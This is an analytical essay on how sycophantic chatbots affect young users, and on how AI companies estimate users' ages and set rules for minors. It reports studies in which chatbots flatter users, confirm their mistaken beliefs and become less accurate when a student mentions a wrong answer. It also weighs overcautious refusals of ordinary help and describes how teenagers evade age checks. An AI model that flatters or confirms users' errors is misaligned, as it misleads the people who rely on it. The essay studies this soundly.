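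Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, whose average age was 38. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight exchanges. Here is how the people who got agreement compared with those who got criticism:

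| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right was about 5.2 on a seven-point scale after agreement and 4.2 after criticism. The effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, presumably because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

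People trusted the agreeable AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again, so a company that trains its AI on user satisfaction has a reason to keep it agreeable.

A warm tone didn't change people's belief that they were right or their willingness to reconcile. This counts against Jiao and colleagues' proposed penalty on matching a user's emotional tone, because telling people they were right did as much damage in a cool tone as in a warm one.

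Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study that assigned 2,800 people to chats with no label, a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or that warning plus a description of the harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. A school lesson on how chatbots flatter may need to include practice at asking for the other person's side, as the Stanford researchers recommend.

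All three Stanford experiments compared agreement with criticism, and none included people who got no advice. The one-point gap in the live chat could therefore mean that agreement made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. That finding supports the earlier worry about answering "my friends hate me" with only "that sounds really hard, tell me more".

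Cinoo Lee told reporters that the implications could be "even more critical for kids and teenagers", who are still learning to handle conflict. This is a reasonable expectation, but the experiments didn't test it. They did find that people who saw the adviser as objective were swayed more, so future studies could test whether young people see chatbots that way. Flattery could affect 13-year-olds more than adults if 13-year-olds think of chatbots as neutral machines, or less if they are more sceptical of machines than adults are.

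The evidence on how chatbots affect children's quarrels is mostly anecdotal so far. Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in New York, told Sparks that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support have become less willing to sort out problems with each other. But pupils who already found this hard may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

### How true examples can mislead

An agreeable assistant can mislead someone without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind it, which in the paper's version is "three even numbers". Many people guess "even numbers going up by two". If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12 as another example, the example is correct but also fits their guess, so it doesn't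 expose the mistake.

Say a player thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely, and that only one in ten sets of three even numbers goes up by two. If the chatbot picks at random from the sets that obey the true rule, it is ten times as likely to pick one that goes up by two when the narrow rule is true. On seeing 8-10-12, the player should become about 91% sure of the narrow rule:

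0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

A second such example should raise the player's confidence to 99%. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the player's guess would offer 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so the player's confidence should stay at 50%. The player's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot ignored their guess when choosing the example.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Write *h* for a possible rule, *h\** for the player's guess and *d* for an example. The player updates in the usual way:

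*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

An unbiased chatbot draws each example *d* from *p*(*d* | true rule), and over many examples the player comes to believe the true rule, provided it was among the rules they considered. A sycophantic chatbot draws *d* from *p*(*d* | *h\**), where *h\** is the player's guess. Players guess each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it, so the average belief in each rule across many players stays unchanged. If 70 players in 100 began by guessing a wrong rule, about 70 will still do so afterwards, but they will be more confident in it.

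To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 adults aged 18 to 82 play three rounds with different versions of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
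| However it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players using the chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as those using one told to confirm their guesses. With a fifth version, which praised players enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so praise doesn't seem to explain the ordinary chatbot's poor result. The drop in confidence among players who saw random examples was mostly healthy, because they had learned that their first guess was wrong.

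The game took about five minutes and nobody cared much about the answer, so the results may not apply to how people hold on to beliefs about their friends. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating. The difference between examples that contradicted the guess (14.1%) and examples that fitted it (8.4%) could be due to chance.

The same mechanism can operate when an assistant challenges young users by asking questions, as Kurian recommends, because questions, like examples, can be selected to fit what the user already believes. If a 14-year-old writes that their friends hate them, asking "Have they ignored you before?" will almost certainly support the fear, since almost everyone has had a message ignored. Asking "When did one of them last message you first?" could produce evidence for or against it.

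### When agreeable advice still helps

Another experiment found that a flattering assistant can make people less extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

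The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who had talked to nobody. Chatbot users also did slightly better on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

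When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, the benefit shrank and was no longer clearly different from that of having no chat. Flattery did harm, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed that harm.

Agreeable advice could be worse for people who know less about a subject, as young users often do. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it. Suppose a chatbot favours what the user already wants by listing five reasons for it and three against. An adult who is leaning towards buying shares might already know four of the reasons to buy and none of the reasons not to, so the list would give them one new reason to buy and three not to. A 12-year-old who wants to spend their savings on a game might know only one of the reasons to buy it. The list would give them four new reasons to buy and three not to, which could push them further towards buying it.

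The assistant also has less information to offset its own flattery when it advises on the unanswered message than when it advises on choosing shares. It knows a good deal about investing, but has only one paragraph about these friends. It can still point out that people miss messages, a possibility an upset user may have overlooked.

### Three weeks of agreement

Habitual use may matter more than a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

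By the end of the three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their preference for people was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people. These changes are small, but a 13-year-old might use the same assistant for much longer.

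The agreeable chatbot left people more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but not clearly more certain than the neutral one did. In a separate test with 1,099 people, agreeable replies didn't increase blame for the other person in a conflict any more than neutral ones did. Part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the critical replies, or people may again have thought the neutral chatbot was agreeing with them.

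When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, enjoyed the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and found it less useful. People may want more agreement about a quarrel than about an investment, or they may like flattery only in moderation.

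Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone talks to a model. Short experiments could therefore understate the effect on a teenager who talks to an assistant for hours.

### What young people prefer

The closest experiment with young people tested how a chatbot talks, not whether it agrees with users. For *I am here for you* (2025), Kim, Xie and Yang recruited 284 pairs of parents and 11- to 15-year-olds. Each person read two short conversations in which a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

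In one conversation, the chatbot talks like a friend. It says "I care", tells the pupil that their ideas "matter so much" and promises to have their back whatever happens. In the other, it is supportive but plainer, and says that AI doesn't have feelings. In both, it encourages the pupil to raise the matter with the group.

| Preferred chatbot | 11- to 15-year-olds | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 67% | 53% |
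| Plain | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

These figures leave out people who weren't sure or wanted neither, including 31 of the young people. The young people trusted the friend-like chatbot more and felt closer to it, but didn't find it clearly more helpful.

Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the friend-like style may appeal most to vulnerable adolescents. That is partly right, but the friend-like group's anxiety was ordinary. They scored 51 on a scale where the average for young people is 50, while the few who preferred the plain chatbot were calmer than average, at 45. On family relationships, where the average is also 50, the friend-like group scored 47 and the plain group 52. Two-thirds of the sample preferred the friend-like chatbot,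 so it would be a mistake to think of the typical adolescent who prefers it as troubled.

The study is weak evidence about sycophancy, because neither conversation contains a false belief for the chatbot to correct. The friend-like chatbot falsely claims to care, but an assistant could be warm without claiming that. The results also can't show whether unhappy pupils would come to depend on a friend-like chatbot, because participants only read the conversations.

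The difference between the generations is also hard to interpret. According to the study's introduction, parents chose for their child, but its description of the procedure suggests they chose for themselves. If they chose for their child, the table compares what young people like with what parents think is good for their children. An adult might well pick the plain chatbot for a 12-year-old but the friend-like one for themselves.

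Young people look for more than warmth in a chatbot. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) found that warm or professional characters built children's trust, while characters that were dismissive, or too casual about something serious, reduced it. So an assistant that disagrees kindly needn't lose a young user's trust, though a dismissive correction might. The study also found that children could judge a chatbot better after testing it themselves.

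*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) used AI programs to simulate students consulting a chatbot. Such a simulation can suggest what to look for, but it can't establish how a real 13-year-old reacts to flattery, because the simulated students' behavior depends on their designers and the models used.

### Getting the answer instead of a hint

Giving pupils the answers they ask for is also deference. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. While practising maths, some pupils used a plain chatbot, some used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some worked without AI. They all later took a test without help.

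Pupils who used a plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

For example, suppose pupils working alone solved 40 of 100 practice problems and then scored 60 on the test. Pupils using the plain chatbot would have solved about 59 and scored about 50, while those given hints would have solved about 91 and scored about 60.

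A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were excellent. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, much like the people in the Bjorks' research who thought they had learned painters' styles better by the less effective method. An assistant that judges its teaching by whether pupils feel they are learning would give them too many ready answers.

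This experiment is the best support so far for making a pupil work at 3x + 5 = 20 before showing them the answer. But the hints only prevented a loss and didn't leave pupils better at maths than ordinary practice did, so the experiment doesn't establish that a tutoring chatbot beats a worksheet. It also had no adult group, and adults who let a chatbot do their practice might lose just as much.

The experiment is partly out of date because it used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should help pupils who read the explanations. But greater accuracy also makes copying more tempting, and pupils who copy correct answers still miss the practice.

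Later studies of assistants that withhold answers are encouraging but not decisive. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI asked about strategy and wasn't allowed to supply answers. It concludes that AI used this way can help students manage their own learning, but the AI was only one part of the programme, so its effect is hard to isolate. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites a study in which primary pupils got better at word problems with a chatbot that adjusted its help to each of them. It rightly calls the result promising but too little to generalise from.

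*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no clear difference in university students' learning between the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT and the weaker version before it. If that holds for newer models and younger pupils, how an assistant helps may matter more than how capable it is.

Agreeable models can also give less accurate answers. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) had five OpenAI models answer questions as if for a student. The models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by as much when the student mentioned the right one. A model that normally gets 80% right could therefore be 95% accurate for a student who already knows the answer, but 65% accurate for one who is mistaken. The students who most need correcting would then be the least likely to get it. This should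 affect adults and 12-year-olds equally when they are mistaken, but 12-year-olds are mistaken about more things.

### Which comparisons exist

The studies that directly compare young people with adults look at something close to flattery rather than flattery itself. Children gave in to a group of robots that were plainly wrong, while adults didn't. Young teenagers shifted their opinions about risk further towards other people's than adults did. Younger children were also worse than older children and adults at deciding when a disagreement should change their minds. These findings make it plausible that an agreeable assistant would sway young users more than adults.

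No published experiment seems to have given young people and adults the same flattering assistant and compared the effects on their beliefs or friendships, or how quickly each group recovered when the flattery stopped. Nor does any seem to have tested whether ready answers set back a 15-year-old's learning more than a 35-year-old's.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could repeat the Stanford live chat with teenagers, giving half of them an assistant like the ones they already use and the other half a more candid one, so that no one is exposed to extra flattery. They would have to run the same comparison with adults.

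A study comparing teenagers with adults would need to be large. In the Stanford live-chat study of 800 adults, agreement from the AI raised people's belief that they were right by 1.03 points, give or take 0.23. With the same precision, a study of 800 teenagers and 800 adults could reliably detect a stronger effect on teenagers only if it were about 1.5 points, nearly 50% larger than the effect on adults. It could easily miss a smaller difference, so a finding of "no difference" from a few dozen pupils would be very weak evidence that the two groups respond alike.

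## Whether an assistant can know a user's age

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that flattery harms 14-year-olds far more than adults. A developer could apply this finding only to users it had identified as 14, and a message like "nobody answered me" doesn't show whether the user is 14 or 40. Methods of establishing a user's age are called age assurance, and some laws now require it.

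### Birthdays, phones and passports

The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth when someone opens an account. The company learns very little about the user, and a child can get past the check by lying. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* assessed the mode that OpenAI launched for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026. Testers opened accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof of age. They also detected no difference in how it treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. So ChatGPT doesn't appear to give older teenagers more latitude, even when they give their real date of birth.

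A parent who sets up a child's phone usually enters the child's age, and the phone or its app store can then pass an age range to an app. The app receives only a range such as "13 to 15", and the child has less chance to lie. But the range is based on the age of the person the device is registered to, so it will be wrong for a 9-year-old who borrows their father's tablet. It also may not reach a chatbot that the child opens in a browser on a school computer.

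Checking a passport or driving licence is more accurate, but it collects much more personal data. The checker usually needs a picture of the document and a selfie to compare with it, because a teenager could otherwise send in a parent's licence. Adults without a suitable document can't pass the check.

### Estimating age from a face

Software can also estimate someone's age from a selfie alone, without a name, and the company can delete the picture straight afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these programs on millions of photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which NIST keeps updating.

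Because the programs are often wrong by several years, a website that has to keep out under-18s may set a "challenge age" of 25. Anyone the program estimates to be 25 or over gets in, and everyone else has to prove their age some other way. In the August 2025 results, the best of 33 programs estimated that 1.9% of 17-year-olds were 25 or over, and the worst 52%. For 14-year-olds, the range was 0.1% to 25%. A higher challenge age catches more minors but also requires more adults to prove their age. When NIST raised it to 28, one program from the British company Yoti let through 1.9% of 17-year-olds instead of 6.7%.

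Accuracy varies with the person and the picture. The same Yoti program judged 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia to be 25 or over, compared with 2% of the boys. Of the first six programs that NIST tested, four made larger errors when people wore glasses, and four did worst on webcam pictures from the border, so they may also do badly on selfies taken in dim bedrooms. NIST didn't test the effects of make-up or disguises. The newest programs are better, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and the gaps between groups were still shrinking in May 2026.

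Giving teenagers more latitude as they mature would also require an assistant to tell their ages apart. According to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*, a leading age-estimation program in October 2024 was wrong by 1.9 years on average for 13- to 16-year-olds, and correctly placed 57% of them in that age range. If its errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low, it would judge someone who is exactly 14 to be older than someone who is exactly 16 about 27% of the time. Newer programs should do better, but an assistant that used selfies to decide whether to give a 16-year-old more latitude than a 14-year-old would still often get them the wrong way round.

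### How OpenAI predicts age

Predicting age from behaviour requires no extra information from the user, because it relies on what the company already knows. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* described a model that uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics they talk about. As OpenAI had said it would, ChatGPT defaults to the safer experience when the system is unsure of a user's age or has incomplete information.

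Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that since 18 August, OpenAI has automatically placed all users it predicts are under 18 in the teen version of ChatGPT. The prediction can change, so an adult may be moved to the teen version after months in the ordinary one. They then get an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID.

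The system classifies people only as under 18 or as 18 and over. If it correctly classifies a 9-year-old as under 18, the child gets a mode that OpenAI designed for teenagers.

The best available error rate is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million people under 18 who use it each week.

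OpenAI did much worse in Common Sense Media's own test. Testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. None of the accounts switched to teen mode.

The test result is hard to reconcile with a system that catches 88% of minors, but the two results may describe different groups. Stated age is one of the signals the system uses, so the 12% miss rate could come from a group that included many teenagers who gave their real birthday and were easy to spot, whereas every account in this test claimed to be 19. The system may also need more than a week of use, or habits that testers can't easily fake. Several accounts are too few to give an error rate, but they show that someone can repeatedly tell ChatGPT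 they are 13 and still have their account treated as an adult's. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, written for the institute that ran the test, Fowler (2026) wants OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to check ages more strictly before letting anyone in.

### Half of teen mode could be adults

Even an accurate classifier makes a surprising number of mistakes when minors are a small share of users. ChatGPT has over a billion users a week, according to Common Sense Media, so about one in ten is a minor. Take 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and a classifier that is right 90% of the time for both groups:

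| | Placed in teen mode | Placed in adult mode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 90 | 10 |
| 900 adults | 90 | 810 |

The classifier correctly identifies nine in ten adults, yet half of the people in teen mode are adults. Adult mode looks much more accurate, since only 10 of its 820 users are minors.

The proportions get worse if many teenagers give their real age. Suppose 60 of the 100 minors do so and go straight into teen mode. The classifier then has to find the other 40 among 940 people. At the same accuracy, it finds 36 of them and again wrongly moves 90 adults, so 71% of the people it moves are adults.

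OpenAI could misplace fewer adults by requiring more evidence before it moves anyone into teen mode, but it would then miss more minors. If it catches 88 of the 100 minors and wants three-quarters of the people in teen mode to be minors, it can misplace only about 29 of the 900 adults, or 3%. It isn't clear how many adults it actually misplaces. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in teen mode after the launch, but we can't tell from complaints how common the problem is.

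### How sure the assistant needs to be

Whether these mistakes matter depends on what teen mode does to people. Let *p* be the probability that a user is a minor, C_false the cost of treating an adult as a minor, and C_miss the cost of treating a minor as an adult. If the assistant applies a teen setting, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it doesn't, the average cost is *p* × C_miss. It should therefore apply the setting when

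*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Here are three things an assistant might do differently for a minor, with invented costs:

| Change for minors | C_false | C_miss | Apply when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a correction more fully | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Ask for an attempt before giving a homework answer | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Refuse to discuss a personal problem | 20 | 5 | 80% |

A guess that a user is young can be reliable enough to justify a fuller correction but far too unreliable to justify refusing help with a personal problem. If the user is actually an adult, the fuller correction wastes a few seconds, while the refusal may leave them with nobody else to ask that night.

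About 10% of users are minors, so even when an assistant knows nothing about a user, the chance that the user is a minor is above the 5% threshold. The assistant should therefore explain corrections more fully to everybody. This is the best practical argument for a single standard of candour.

Evidence about age matters for changes that burden users more. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and minors are 20 times as likely as adults to ask about a locker combination. That question raises the odds that the user is a minor from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. At that probability, the assistant should ask the user to attempt their homework before it helps, but it still shouldn't refuse to talk about a quarrel with a friend.

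Serious danger also changes the result for refusals. For the 15-year-old who wants an excuse to meet a stranger from an online game, C_miss might be 500 instead of 5, which would lower the threshold for refusing to about 4%. But refusing every adult who wants an excuse would be absurd, so it makes more sense for the assistant to ask who the excuse is for and how old the user is, since an honest answer would settle most cases.

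OpenAI's system gives each account one label, and that label switches on all of teen mode, so the system can't apply some changes without the others. Defaulting to teen mode when in doubt is sensible for fuller explanations but hard to defend for refusals. A developer could instead set a separate threshold for each change.

A wrong age estimate also affects the company and the user differently. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults on the cheaper plans may see advertisements but teenagers don't. An adult put in teen mode by mistake might be glad to avoid the advertisements, while OpenAI loses the income. If OpenAI chose the threshold based on its own losses, it might choose a higher one than users would want.

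### What users give up

To find minors, OpenAI has to examine adults' habits too. A 50-year-old's chats about divorce, for example, may contribute to a guess about their age. Someone who objects can verify their age through Persona, if that option is available, and OpenAI will then stop predicting it, but they have to provide a selfie or an ID. OpenAI has called such checks "a privacy compromise for adults" and a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

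Collecting identity documents also creates a risk of theft. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' IDs, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* notes that Persona serves Roblox, Reddit and Substack as well as OpenAI. A breach at Persona could therefore affect people who have never used ChatGPT. If checks come in at a steady rate, a company that deletes the images within a week exposes about 2% as many to theft as one that keeps them for a year.

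Some adults are probably more likely than others to be put in teen mode. A man who left school at 14 and is now working through eighth-grade maths asks about the same topics as an eighth grader. So does a teacher who writes eighth-grade worksheets, but she can prove her age more easily than he can if he has no passport. Adults with learning disabilities may ask simple questions about friendship or depend on their parents for lifts. If a system also used writing style, which isn't among the signals that OpenAI lists, people writing in a second language could look younger than they are. I know of no published error rates for any of these groups in OpenAI's system.

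Facial estimation could misjudge the age of some of the same people when they appeal, because certain genetic conditions affect how old a face looks. NIST breaks its results down by sex, region of birth and glasses, but not by disability. An assistant that then told a 30-year-old with a learning disability to ask a parent would insult them in a way they have probably experienced before.

### Getting round the check

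The easiest way for a teenager to try to get the adult version is to give a false birthday, which the system didn't notice in a week of testing. They could also have an adult, such as a 19-year-old cousin, take the verification selfie. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) points out that a teenager who verifies as an adult leaves teen mode entirely. Because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, one false verification could keep a teenager in the adult version until they turn 18.

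Teenagers can also use the assistant without logging in. Prediction relies heavily on account history, which logged-out users don't have. Torney and Radesky noted that when OpenAI launched teen mode, it had yet to explain how it would detect logged-out teenagers. If OpenAI applied its rule about incomplete information strictly, everyone who was logged out would get the teen version. Adults would lose little from changes such as fuller explanations. But those who wanted the ordinary version would have a reason to log in, which would let OpenAI collect more data about them.

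Evasion also changes who is left in teen mode. The 14-year-olds who stay are mostly those who told the truth about their age or didn't mind being there, and those who leave may include the ones most determined to be told what they want to hear. If the adult assistant flatters more than the teenage one, those who leave will end up with the worse assistant because of the age check.

### Responding to need instead of age

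An assistant could ignore age and respond to what the user says in the conversation. Someone who has decided after one unanswered message that all their friends hate them needs to hear how weak the evidence is, whether they are 14 or 40. If they say they have nobody to talk to, the assistant can help them think of someone. This approach would also work when a 9-year-old is using a shared laptop or a teenager has given a false birthday. It also fits the finding that a 16-year-old may reason like an adult when calm but not after a quarrel, since an assistant can't tell from a date of birth which state the user is in.

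Assistants are not very good at recognising when a user needs help. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenage mental health, all four missed clear signs of distress. Its later test of ChatGPT for Teens included 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for a helpline, a professional or some other medical resource, and 26% of ChatGPT's replies to them offered none of these. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for them. The accounts in this test were registered to 13-year-olds, so having the user's age on record didn't prevent either kind of mistake.

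Users can also take back what they have disclosed. One tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote that it was all a joke and told ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it recommended talking to an adult. A frightened 13-year-old might well also claim to have been joking after realising how serious the conversation had become.

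Other young users show no distress. The 15-year-old who is about to meet someone from a game may be cheerful and write well, but the plan is dangerous largely because they are 15. An assistant that looked only for distress would treat them like a confident adult. Guessing people's emotional state can also be more intrusive than guessing their age, especially if the company stores the guesses. Using signs of distress only within the current conversation would be less intrusive, but the assistant would then miss a problem that builds over several weeks.

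A developer can combine the two approaches by having the assistant use whatever age the user mentions. ChatGPT did part of this in the tests. In a reply Fowler quotes, it wrote "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the account remained an adult account. The assistant could treat a statement like "I'm 13" as strong evidence for the rest of that conversation, without waiting for the account's label to change. Few adults would claim to be 13, and a novelist writing a 13-year-old's dialogue could explain. However, Common Sense Media warns that parents who see replies like ChatGPT's may assume the teenage protections are on.

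When a user's age matters and they haven't mentioned it, the assistant can ask. The 15-year-old might answer "19", but some teenagers will tell the truth, especially if the assistant explains that it is asking because the meeting could be dangerous. An adult can answer in a couple of seconds.

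## What companies tell their assistants to do with minors

If the 15-year-old gives an honest age, the assistant's next reply depends largely on rules its developer wrote. Those rules could make the assistant disagree with a minor more or less readily, withhold answers it would give an adult, or involve a parent or teacher sooner. Companies have published a good deal about involving adults and a fair amount about homework, but almost nothing about disagreeing with minors.

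### OpenAI's four commitments

OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles in December 2025, after previewing them with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. They rest on four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even over other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships, and point teenagers to people and services they can trust.
- Treat teenagers like teenagers, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults".
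- Be open with them about what to expect.

OpenAI's commitments to put safety first and encourage offline support fit the case for handing young users over to adults. Its commitment to treat teenagers like teenagers is closer to the case for giving them more latitude as they mature. OpenAI also applies its honesty rules to users of every age. These views can conflict, and the commitments determine which takes priority only when safety is at stake.

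OpenAI's promise not to condescend to teenagers rules out some bad replies but doesn't settle which reply the assistant should give. Suppose a 17-year-old writes, "I'm quitting the school band so I can work Saturdays. Help me tell the teacher." Answering "That's a big decision! Have you talked to your parents?" would be condescending. But the assistant could ask whether Saturday is the only shift available, suggest staying until the concert, or just write the message, and OpenAI could defend any of these as treating a teenager like a teenager. It could defend the same replies to a 13-year-old, since its commitments are the same for everyone from 13 to 17.

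The rules are more definite about secrets. OpenAI lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects where ChatGPT should take extra care with teenagers. The 15-year-old who wants an excuse to meet a stranger from a game is making such a request. But a 13-year-old with a violent father might ask how to hide a helpline call from him, and keeping that secret protects the child. An assistant that treated all hiding from parents as a warning sign would handle that case badly.

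### Rules about friendship, not agreement

Neither the four commitments nor the rules OpenAI added when it launched its teen mode in August 2026 change how readily ChatGPT tells a teenager that they are wrong. Under the new wording, quoted in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the model shouldn't suggest to users under 18 that it has personal feelings for them, claim to them that it is conscious, or imply that it has a body. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that it shouldn't use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence.

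These rules mostly govern what ChatGPT says about itself and its relationship with the user. For example, it could flatter the 14-year-old with the unanswered message in three ways. "They hate you, but you'll always have me" would break the new rules because it encourages dependence. "I'm so proud of you for seeing through them" would also break them because it implies a feeling. "You're right, they clearly hate you" would distort the teenager's beliefs most directly, but only the honesty rules for all ages forbid it.

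OpenAI has tightened its rules for teenagers on one kind of obsequiousness but not on uncritical agreement, to use the terms of Rehani and colleagues' sycophancy scale. Someone who thinks assistants should be equally candid with users of all ages would be content with that, provided the rules for everyone work, but these rules offer no support to those who want assistants to challenge younger users more.

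OpenAI does restrict what ChatGPT will say about a teenager's appearance. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), the company sets out the minimum protections it wants for users under 18 on any AI system, including that the system shouldn't reinforce harmful body ideals through appearance ratings. So if a 14-year-old uploads a selfie and asks for a score out of ten, the assistant should refuse to give one, whether candid or flattering. This seems a good limit to me, because a score would tell the teenager almost nothing true, and a low one could hurt for years.

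The blueprint also says companies shouldn't build AI systems in ways that "intentionally" encourage emotional overreliance or secrecy from parents. The word "intentionally" excludes a lot, since training on raters' preferences can make an assistant sycophantic without anybody intending it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI sets a better standard, asking for safeguards against encouraging overreliance without mentioning intent.

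OpenAI offers similar rules to other developers. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), the company wrote a set of policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that reads text and flags whatever breaks a written rule. The policies cover six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals
- dangerous activities
- romantic or violent roleplay
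- goods and services with an age limit

A developer who used all six policies would still let a reply like "yes, they clearly hate you" through. everyone.ai, which advised on the project, has since written its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which comes closer to covering such replies.

The policies are ordinary written instructions, so a developer could add one about candour, such as "Flag any reply that states as fact something the user has only guessed about another person." The model might not apply it well, because it would have to distinguish an observation, such as "they all laughed when I sat down", from a guess, such as "they all hate me".

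### Homework

Adults and teenagers can both use ChatGPT's Study Mode, but OpenAI steers teenagers towards it more strongly. Study Mode works through a problem with hints, questions and checks of understanding rather than giving a ready answer. In teen mode, when a user seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, a reminder directs them to Study Mode. A teenager or a parent can also set Study Hours, during which eligible new chats start in Study Mode.

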